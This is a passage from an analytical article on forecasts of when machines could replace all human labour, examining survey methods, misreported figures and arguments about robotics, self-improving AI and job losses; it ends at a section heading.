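Henshall compares the years in which three forecasts reach a 50% probability: 2033 for Epoch's model, 2047 for the experts and 2070 for the superforecasters. He treats all three as dates for AGI, but Epoch's is for transformative AI and the experts' is for HLMI. He also attributes 2047 to "the median expert", but it comes from the average of all the experts' curves.

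The superforecasters' date comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the organisers asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The organisers did not ask when the probability would reach 50%. A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 medians reaches 50% in about 2077, so the 2070 in TIME presumably comes from a differently shaped curve.

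After the tournament, the organisers asked a question much more directly about labour. They defined AGI as "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or AI having transformed the world to a comparable degree. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, whereas Henshall's chart shows superforecasters giving AGI an even chance by that year. Forecasters again gave a much later date when the question mentioned labour. The answers are rough because the forecasters had no incentive to be accurate this time. Hadshar points out that about 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

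Epoch and the superforecasters differ partly because they expect spending on training to grow at different rates. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives Epoch's range for yearly growth as 34% to 91%, and the superforecasters' as 6% to 11%. Over ten years, growth of 34% a year multiplies spending by almost nineteen, while growth of 11% multiplies it by less than three. Someone could fully accept the scaling hypothesis and still expect a late date if they thought companies would stop paying for larger models.

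### What each article reported

| | Roser | Henshall |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | In the main text and charts | In the main text, also called AGI |
| FAOL | In the appendix, with the 2016 date | Not mentioned |
| Robots and physical work | Doctors and drivers among the examples, but no discussion of robots | Not discussed |
| Feasibility and adoption | Separated only in survey wording quoted in the appendix | HLMI described as "feasible", but adoption not discussed |

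Roser had a partial excuse for leaving FAOL out of the charts, because AI Impacts had not yet published the FAOL forecast from its 2022 survey. He reports the 77-year gap between the 2016 survey's forecasts for tasks and occupations in the appendix, but the main text mentions only that wording can have large effects, without giving the size of the effect or noting that it concerned jobs.

Henshall had access to the newer date for all occupations, 2116, which the abstract of Grace and colleagues' preprint gives two sentences after the 2047 date for all tasks. He leaves it out, although he mentions warnings that AI able to replace people at any task might "replace human labor entirely". Including it would have taken little space. 80,000 Hours, for example, reports in its main text that researchers gave the automation of all occupations only a 20% chance by 2079, and says the reason for the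 gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is unclear.

The neglect of physical work matters more in Henshall's article because his evidence of progress is almost all about text, whereas Roser's surveys at least covered physical tasks in principle. Both articles move quickly past adoption, from what machines could do to how they would change society. Even forecasters who expect AGI soon do not assume that everyone would stop working. On Metaculus, 28 forecasters put the share of Americans employed five years after AGI at about 40%, compared with roughly 60% now.

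### Which claims the articles support

Both articles support the claim that experts disagree about when machines could do every task. Henshall reports that 10% of the experts gave AGI an even chance by 2030, while 18% did not expect to reach that point until after 2100. The articles give weaker support for the claim that experts disagree about whether it could happen at all. Roser says that a few experts think it never will, but gives no number, and Henshall's 18% could include people who would have chosen a date such as 2110.

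The safest of the claims is that most of the surveyed experts think full automation is possible, as long as this means automation of tasks rather than occupations. Nine in ten of the experts in Roser's first chart gave it a 50% chance within a century, so they must think it can happen. For occupations, the only evidence in either article is the 2138 date in Roser's appendix, which AI Impacts calculated with curves that assume full automation will happen eventually.

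The dates in both articles are for tasks, and they mark when the chance reaches 50%. They therefore don't support the claim that machines will probably be able to do all human work by a given date. Calling something likely would require the date for a higher probability. Roser suggests in a footnote that researchers should pay more attention to thresholds such as 80%.

### Figures that are now out of date

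Newer forecasts have replaced most of the main dates in the two articles:

| Forecast | Date in the article | Newer date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI researchers | 2061 (Roser) | 2047, from 2023 |
| FAOL, AI researchers | 2138 (Roser's appendix) | 2116, from 2023 |
| General AI, Metaculus | 2040 (Roser) | November 2030, from 2026 |
| AGI, superforecasters | 2070 (Henshall) | 2047 if it arrives before 2100, from 2026 |

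The 2047 date Henshall gave is still the latest in the table for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though AI Impacts' 2024 survey has apparently moved the estimate earlier. The two to three years Amodei gave ended in August 2026, when machines still could not do much physical work.

The Metaculus date rose by two years to 2033 in the twelve months to February 2026, then fell to 2030 later that year.

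The superforecasters' newer date, 2047, comes from a different question than the old one. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, and defined AGI by non-physical work only. The median superforecaster gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and the 2047 date applies only if it does.

Cotra now treats intellectual and physical ability separately. In predictions for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the world's leading expert in every field, and a 2.5% chance to AI systems that could maintain their own hardware and keep growing in number if no people were left to help them.

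## What forecasting panels and surveys of economists expect

The surveys of AI researchers concern feasibility rather than adoption. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked several groups about both AI and its effects on the American economy. Their main measure of work was the labour force participation rate.

Karger's team invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 of them, or 3%, completed the questionnaire. After removing those who did not meet the inclusion criteria, the team had 69 economists and 52 AI experts, 27 from industry and 25 from policy. The survey also included 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The experts' response rate was a fifth of the 15% that AI Impacts achieved in 2023, even though the team paid $100 an hour, probably because the survey took eight hours.

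The economists who replied were younger and less experienced than those invited, and only 35% were from North America, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to replies from underrepresented groups. They call the respondents "leading economists" in their summary. This is partly fair, since 58% had at least 1,000 citations, but only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel prize winners, that the team had also tried to recruit.

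### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. Some of the main differences were

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Largely automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or even days |
| Software | Half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
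| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Wash dishes as fast as a person | Do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people |

In the rapid scenario, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, write a prize-winning book and negotiate the contract for it. It surpasses paralegals, clerks and customer service agents. Robots can navigate any home and do all the work in automated factories. Few other surveys describe robots' physical abilities in such detail.

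Summaries of the rapid scenario describe different levels of AI capability. The study's abstract refers to "many" cognitive and physical tasks, and its main text to "most". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes AI that can match or surpass the best humans across both kinds of task, which sounds much closer to full substitution.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave 45%, 42% and 13%, and the public 41%, 41% and 18%. AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. Individual economists differed much more than the groups did. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of less than about 7%, and another quarter gave it at least 20%.

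These figures are average probabilities, not shares of respondents. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* mistakes an average for a share when it reports that 61% of economists expect moderate or rapid progress. If every economist had given such progress a 61% chance, the average would still be 61%, but all of them would have thought it more likely than not.

### How many people would still work

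Respondents forecast participation and economic growth unconditionally and under each of the three scenarios. For 2050, the median unconditional forecasts and those for the rapid scenario were

| Group | Participation, unconditional | Participation, rapid | Annual growth, unconditional | Annual growth, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 60.0% | 54.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
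| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 60.0% | 57.7% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues write in their abstract that "experts" forecast growth of "around 4%" in the rapid scenario. Readers can easily mistake this for the economists' forecast, which was 3.5%.

US labour force participation was 62.6% in January 2025, and economists expected it to fall to 61% by 2030 without assuming especially fast AI progress. Their unconditional forecast for 2050 is about four points lower than the Congressional Budget Office's, which has the rate staying near 62%. Little of that difference comes from AI, because the economists' median forecast for 2050 was 59.2% even in the scenario with slow AI progress, only 0.9 points above their unconditional forecast.

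The slow scenario also provides the basis for estimating how much of the fall in the rapid scenario is due to AI. Participation falls by 7 points from its level of 62% in February 2026 if progress is rapid, and by 2.8 points if it is slow. The share due to AI is then

(7 − 2.8) / 7 = 60%,

which Karger and colleagues describe as "roughly half". The remaining 4.2 points, applied to about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, come to 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. They acknowledge that worlds with slow and rapid progress probably differ in more than their AI.

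Karger and colleagues call these "lost jobs", but participation measures something slightly different. People who lose a job and look for another still belong to the labour force, while people who retire early because their investments have done well do not. To estimate how many adults would have a job, one has to subtract the unemployed. Economists expected 6% unemployment in 2050 under rapid progress, and AI experts expected 8%. Combining the medians gives

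55% × 94% ≈ 52% for economists, and 54% × 92% ≈ 50% for AI experts.

So about half of American adults would still have a job twenty years after machines had surpassed people at most tasks.

The economists were far from certain about labour force participation in the rapid scenario. The median economist gave it a 10% chance of being below 45.5% in 2050 and a 10% chance of being above 61%. At 45.5%, about 45 million fewer people would be in the labour force than at today's rate. When Karger's team pooled the economists' forecasts for this scenario, they gave about a 14% chance of participation below 45%. The economists gave rapid progress itself a 14% chance, so the chance of both rapid progress and participation below 45% is about 2%.

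The questionnaire showed respondents historical data, which its designers admit may have kept the forecasts too close to the past.

### What the remaining workers would do

Economists expected care and service work to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. They expected the blue-collar share to fall from 13% to 8% and the white-collar share to stay at about 20%. Superforecasters expected the white-collar share to shrink to 16%, and AI experts expected it to shrink to 18%.

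Economists expect care work to grow even in this scenario, where robots can do nearly all household tasks faster than people. They apparently think that many patients and customers would still want a person, or that the robots would spread slowly. By 2030, they expected employment to rise among personal care workers, health professionals, personal service workers and the armed forces, and to fall among clerks, machine operators and assemblers. Assuming rapid progress made no statistically significant difference to these rankings.

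The forecasts of AI use also suggest slow adoption. Generative AI assisted with about 3% of working hours in 2024. If AI progressed rapidly, economists expected this share to reach 62% by 2050, while superforecasters expected 33%. The superforecasters' estimate implies that people would still do two thirds of their work without generative AI two decades after AI had become better than them at most of it.

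In the rapid scenario, economists expected workers' share of what the economy produces to fall from 55% to 45% by 2050, and AI experts expected it to fall to 40%.

The economists' preferred policies also depend on there being work for people to do. About 72% supported retraining for displaced workers, which is useful only if other jobs exist. Only 14% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. Several economists said, however, that automation might outpace retraining in the rapid scenario.

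None of these forecasts covers a world in which machines can do everything. In the rapid scenario, people still do some tasks better than machines, and workers could move into those tasks. Respondents' written explanations suggest that those who departed from the scenario usually imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The 55% therefore partly reflects forecasts for a world with weaker robots than Karger's team described.

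### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

Tom Cunningham, an economist, argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this with their scenarios and reached the opposite conclusion.

Their method divides up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If *Y* is participation in 2050 and *S* is the scenario, then

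Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*]).

The first term is the average spread of outcomes within each scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average outcomes. Each term can be divided into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between forecasters.

The team had asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast. It therefore treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario and worked out the distribution that would make each person's answers consistent. For between 11% and 21% of economists, depending on the question, no such distribution existed, and the team left them out. The results for participation in 2050 were

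| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Economists' own uncertainty about participation within a scenario | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about participation within a scenario | 39.7% |
| Economists' own uncertainty linked to which scenario will happen | 3.5% |
| Disagreement linked to which scenario will happen | 0.2% |

Disagreement about what would happen within a scenario matters about two hundred times as much as disagreement about which scenario will happen. Individuals' own uncertainty is larger than either.

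A rough calculation shows why the choice of scenario matters so little. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and expected participation of 55% if it happened. For their overall forecast to be 58.3%, they must expect about 58.8% otherwise, a difference of 3.8 points. The variance between the two scenarios is then

0.14 × 0.86 × 3.8² ≈ 1.7.

The total variance is about 45 (6.7²), so the choice of scenario accounts for about 4% of it. The published figures add up to 3.7%. If economists had expected rapid progress to put most people out of work, the scenarios would differ by ten times as much, and economists' views on the pace of AI would matter a great deal.

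The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, which weakens the result for 2050. Two economists might agree about 2030 but expect AI to progress very differently over the following twenty years, and the method would count this as disagreement about the economy. The forecasts for 2030 avoid that problem and show a similar pattern. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 11.6% of the variance in participation, while disagreement linked to the choice of scenario accounts for 0.2%.

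It is less clear that economists disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI, as the abstract has it. Two economists who assume the same scenario may give different forecasts because they disagree about immigration or the retirement age. Most of the variance also comes from scenarios in which AI is less capable. For economic growth in 2030, the standard deviation was 1.98 points under rapid progress and 1.36 otherwise. Weighted by their probabilities, the variances are

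0.14 × 1.98² ≈ 0.55 and 0.86 × 1.36² ≈ 1.59,

so about three quarters of the variance within scenarios comes from slow and moderate progress. The study does show that economists who agree about AI in 2030 can still disagree widely about the economy.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute runs LEAP, a three-year project with more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. LEAP also surveys members of the public. Because many of the same people answer each time, it can show whether individuals have changed their minds, which the AI Impacts surveys mostly cannot.

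In the eighth wave of its survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. Respondents used a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most respondents, including members of the public, stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

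Respondents in the same wave also answered questions about when AGI would arrive and what would enable or block it by 2040. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much as a person. A footnote in the institute's summary gives a stricter definition, in which AI outperforms the best human on the vast majority of such tasks.

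This is harder to achieve than HLMI in one respect, because the system is compared with a very good worker, but easier in others, because it may fail at a tenth of the tasks, may cost more than the people it would replace, and does not need a robot. The definition covers most of an accountant's work but not a home nurse's job.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2050 date is therefore not a 50% date in the sense that AI Impacts uses. Multiplying by the 80% gives

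| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

If the overall chance rises in a straight line between the last two rows, it reaches 50% in about 2058. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions. Machines that could also do all physical work would presumably arrive later. LEAP covered robotics in a separate wave.

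The experts expected much faster progress in software. They thought there was an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on programming tasks that take a person eight hours. That is about twenty years before they expected AI to do nearly all office work.

Superforecasters gave dates of 2028 for the programming tasks and 2047 for AGI, both earlier than the experts' dates. In an earlier wave, by contrast, experts expected more progress wherever the two groups differed, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most.

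When LEAP's members considered the three scenarios in February 2026, they gave rapid progress a higher probability than respondents to Karger's survey had. Their economic forecasts were still similar to those of the survey's respondents, which fits the finding that views about how fast AI will progress have little influence on views about the economy.

The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, again tied economic forecasts to the scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 after rapid progress, and gave a one in ten chance of at least 10%. The 5% forecast is close to the 5.3% that AI experts in Karger's study forecast for the United States, and well above the economists' 3.5%. Some panellists feared that AI would stop workers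 in poorer countries from making the move into more productive jobs that workers in earlier developing economies had made.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP asked its panel to forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI's progress. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. LEAP's first report, in November 2025, described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, although the question hadn't asked for that probability.

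In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote may have an 80% or 90% chance of winning. Bouchard also imagined asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The share will be close to 0% or 100%, however likely the eruption seems now.

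A blogger who writes as titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Let *p* be a panellist's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share expected to choose it if it does not. The expected share is

*s* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

With *p* at 23%, *a* at 90% and *b* at 20%, *s* is 36%. Someone with these beliefs should therefore answer 36%, not 23%. The difference can be even more serious in the other direction. If a panellist with the same *a* and *b* answered 23%, then *p* would be

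(23% − 20%) / (90% − 20%) ≈ 4%.

The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. LEAP uses squared error, which rewards giving the average of the possible shares. With absolute error, the best answer in this example would be 20%, because the panellist thinks rapid progress is unlikely and expects a 20% share without it.

Few panellists probably did this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of which described the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some likely gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a share of votes, so nobody can say exactly what the 23% means.

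The institute asked about the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while the votes will provide a definite result against which to score the forecasts. Ezra Karger also argued that a panel's judgement is more reliable than that of one stubborn member. Titotal accepted the need for questions that can be scored, but proposed also asking for each person's own probability.

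By 2 December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected its report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It also corrected its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still repeated the original "23% chance" in December. Karger told titotal that the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings, which rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the other results.

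The 14% in Karger's study of economists has a milder form of the same problem. Those respondents did give probabilities, but they were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match. Their answers equal their own probabilities of rapid progress only if they trusted the panel to judge correctly.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario assumes too much progress to be the lowest option. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. The lack of a lower option may have led respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would have. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that the wording "best matching" lets respondents choose the slow scenario even if they expect slower progress, and that some panellists thought AI had already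 reached that scenario. The institute could test whether a lower option changes the answers by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI barely improves.

### Job losses and the limits of current methods

In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed about a thousand AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 64% of the public.

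"Fewer jobs" could mean the loss of one job in a hundred or of nearly all of them. The answers also don't separate whether machines could do the work from whether they would be used to do it. The number of jobs is also different from the share of people working. If participation fell from 62% to 58.3%, as Karger's economists expect, and the adult population grew by about 6%, the labour force would stay the same size.

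The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question did not ask for a date, so this result does not show that most researchers think AGI is far away, though it is sometimes read that way. A researcher could doubt that larger versions of existing systems would be enough and still expect someone to find a better method within ten years. The result is therefore compatible with the even chance of HLMI by 2047 in the AI Impacts survey. It also depends on what respondents counted as a current approach in early 2025, particularly whether they included the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since then.

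## What scientists, economists and company leaders say, and their reasons

Surveys collect many predicted dates but few of the reasons behind them. Individual scientists, economists and company leaders usually explain their predictions, so readers can judge the arguments too. Most of their statements are about something narrower than machines replacing all human labour, such as AGI, office work or a share of today's jobs, although journalists often report them as predictions of full replacement.

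### AGI, office work and all work

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has given one of the few recent dates for full automation itself. Erdil's median is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the record of a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026. Patel's summary does not define full automation, so the date could be for when machines can do all work or for when they actually do it.

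In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil expected that by around 2045 AI would be able to do "literally everything" that people can do remotely. At the time, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of Epoch, were launching Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. If full automation includes at least all remote work, Erdil has moved his date at least five years earlier in less than two years.

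The best-known dates from company leaders are for AGI, which they mostly define by mental abilities. In an earlier interview with Patel, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind defined AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of mental work most people can. Legg has since divided it into two stages, neither of which requires a robot. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, while "full AGI" can also match exceptional achievements, such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Legg gave minimal AGI a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

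Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to an October report (Kanchwala, 2026). By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years, and two months later he said three to five, according to the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026). He has also argued that AGI's main value is in speeding up science rather than automating everyday tasks, so his date is not a forecast about employment.

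John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, expects that within three or four years AI will surpass the top human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer. He said this in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion Patel published in September 2026. 张 (Zhang) summarised the discussion for Chinese readers in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*.

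Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. It would have no body of its own, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

Ajeya Cotra forecasts self-sufficient AI, which could survive and multiply without people. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the editors describe Cotra as thinking it nearly imminent, whereas the journalist Timothy B. Lee believes it might never happen. Such AI would have to do physical work, including running mines, power stations and chip factories. It would not have to do every human job, because some jobs, such as home nursing, would be unnecessary in a world without people.

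### Forecasts of lost jobs

In 2019 Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, predicted that AI could displace about 40% of the world's jobs within 15 years. In December 2026 he called that figure "very conservative" because language models and agents had improved faster than he expected (Ganglani, 2026, *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*). He thinks analysis, strategy and much of the work of carrying out plans are most at risk.

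Lee thinks companies will still need people because AI "can't take accountability", which he calls "a fatal flaw". In his view, somebody must direct the AI workers and answer to the board and shareholders for what they do. He also imagines a company adding 10,000 AI workers. If one person could direct all of them, people would do almost none of the company's work, but AI would still not have replaced all human labour there.

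The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less disruption over roughly the same period. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief* that Acemoglu thinks AI will likely displace 10% of jobs within the next decade. Amodei's best-known warning, from 2025, was only about entry-level office jobs, half of which he said AI could eliminate within one to five years.

None of these figures is a forecast of how many people will be out of work. Ganglani also cites the McKinsey Global Institute, which expects the United States to lose about 36 million jobs by 2035 and create about 41 million. The institute thinks only about one in seven displaced workers will move easily into a new job, so the total number of jobs could rise while many workers still face hardship.

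Several technology companies had softened their claims about replacing human workers by the middle of 2026, according to *AI替代人类，还有多长的路要走？* (杨 [Yang], 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. Elon Musk had earlier predicted that AGI would arrive in 2026 and said that AI could already do more than half of the office jobs that consist of processing information.

Yang attributes the softer tone to public fear and hostility, which included two attacks on Sam Altman's home in April. If Yang is right, company leaders had become more careful about what they said, and their softer tone is not evidence that they had changed their minds about the technology.

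### The case for full substitution

The most general argument is that a worker is a physical system, a brain and a body, and that engineers can in principle build another physical system that gets the same results. If so, no job is permanently beyond machines. The machine need not work the way a person does, just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings.

People who think the mind is more than physical may reject the first premise, but they would also have to show that the non-physical part affects how well someone audits accounts or dresses a wound. A better objection is that machines able to do all human work might be possible but too expensive. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. The top of that range is a hundred times the bottom, and a robot body would be an additional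 cost.

In the formula *F*(*t*) = *q* × *G*(*t*), the physical argument supports a high value for *q*, the chance that machines ever do all human work. It gives no information about *G*, which describes when that would happen.

A second argument, which does concern timing, is that AI can speed up its own development. It has three premises:

- AI systems can do a growing share of AI research.
- The resulting improvements make the next round of research faster.
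- The gain in speed outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

If all three are true, even abilities that now seem distant could arrive within a few years.

There is already evidence for the first two. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

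Erdil doubts the third premise. To produce an explosion, AI would have to keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data until it made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. That would be a 20-fold speed-up, compared with the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues infer. Erdil puts the chance of such an explosion over the next three years at 10–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts it at more than 50%.

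Some other doubts concern what AI systems would have to do to carry out research without human help. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said in the September discussion that AI would have to set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and choose another goal, without going astray over long periods. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten suggested that further progress may require a new kind of system, which existing AI may be unable to invent. Progress could then stall just when it was expected to accelerate.

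Even a successful explosion would begin with software. Automated AI research would lead to automated nursing only if AI's remaining weaknesses also disappeared quickly. Kokotajlo expects problems such as AI's need for far more data than a person to "melt away" as research accelerates. But better software could do physical work such as lifting patients only after enough robots had been built.

The third argument is that competition would force companies to adopt the machines. If machines do a job better and for less, a company that uses them has lower costs than one that employs people. Its competitors must then do the same or lose customers, and eventually even managers who would like to keep their staff can't afford to.

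Competition may take a long time to have this effect. Kai-Fu Lee complains that most chief executives treat AI as a piece of software, setting aside a budget and leaving the installation to the IT department. The economist Tyler Cowen said in a talk that nobody has a good answer to how long it will take to rebuild organisations around AI. He calls the view that it will all happen in a year or two "very, very, very wrong".

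New companies built around AI could overcome that sort of delay by driving older ones out of business, but they would still have to follow laws that apply to everyone. For example, if the law requires a human signature on every audit, no audit firm gains an advantage by dismissing all its accountants.

### The case against it, or for a long delay

Robots have improved more slowly than chatbots partly because they have less data to learn from. Language models learn from text that people have already written, but there is no comparable record of how much force a nurse's hands apply when a patient starts to slip. Erdil told Patel in 2025 that many human skills lack good training data.

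This is a modern form of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The paradox is that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines. Erdil and Matthew Barnett discussed it on an Epoch AI podcast as a reason why agency and common sense remain difficult for AI even as its reasoning improves.

The shortage of data need not last, because developers can train robots in simulations and copy what one robot learns to all the others. But Millidge fears that AI may excel on every test and still cope badly with the real world. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Looking after a patient is much harder than folding laundry, but if Erdil is right, the delay in robotics may be shorter than many survey respondents assumed.

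Another argument that full automation will take time is that AI still lacks several major abilities. Besiroglu told Patel in 2025 that AI had gained about one major ability every three years, first mastering games, then language, then abstract reasoning and programming. If it needed three more, such as agency, coherent work over very long periods and a full understanding of images and sound, gaining them at the same pace would take nine years.

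The computation needed could make the wait longer. Each of the earlier abilities came with roughly a thousandfold increase in the computation used for training, so three more would require about a billionfold increase. Besiroglu thought that only a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold increase was feasible before AI took up a sizeable share of the world's output. At the old rate, that is enough for about one more ability.

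The calculation depends on how one counts abilities, and events have already weakened it. In 2025 Erdil said AI was still very far from being able to play an arbitrary new game from Steam, an online video game shop. Besiroglu said his view would change substantially if AI finished such a game. Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027.

Tacit skills, which people use without being able to explain them, are a further obstacle. Erdil's example was a version of Anthropic's Claude playing *Pokémon Red*. Claude could probably have told a player how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, but it was stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game itself.

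Jobs involve many skills like this, and they are not always obvious from a job's title. According to Erdil, travel agents spend only a small part of their time booking flights and hotels, so automating booking would not automate the job, even though people tend to think it is all that travel agents do.

One reply is that machine learning systems can learn a skill from examples, without anyone explaining it. But employees also learn from their own company's customers, files and mistakes. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks it "totally wrong" that a system such as GPT-6 could automate all office work, because current models are poor at this kind of learning.

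O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates for a single task or company, a model can start to lose its earlier general abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but it also adds less new knowledge. O'Neill, Millidge and Schulman expect companies to get around the problem by releasing new models more often, from every three months to every week, every day and eventually every hour.

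Schulman also said that new models repeatedly amaze their users and then, after a while, start to seem slow-witted. He thinks this may happen more times than people expect, but he still forecasts that AI will overtake the experts within three or four years.

Another argument is that some work is valuable because a person does it. Patients may want a human therapist and audiences a human singer. Restrepo replies that enough computation might make up for anything a machine lacks. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and never tires, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a person. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman doctor because it lacked a human touch.

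The reply is most convincing for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, and less convincing where the person is part of what the customer is buying. For example, a machine can't be the human world chess champion, even though it can play better than the champion. The survey definition of HLMI excludes such cases, so this argument gives little reason to expect HLMI later, but it does give a reason to think some people would still have paid work afterwards.

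### Comparative advantage

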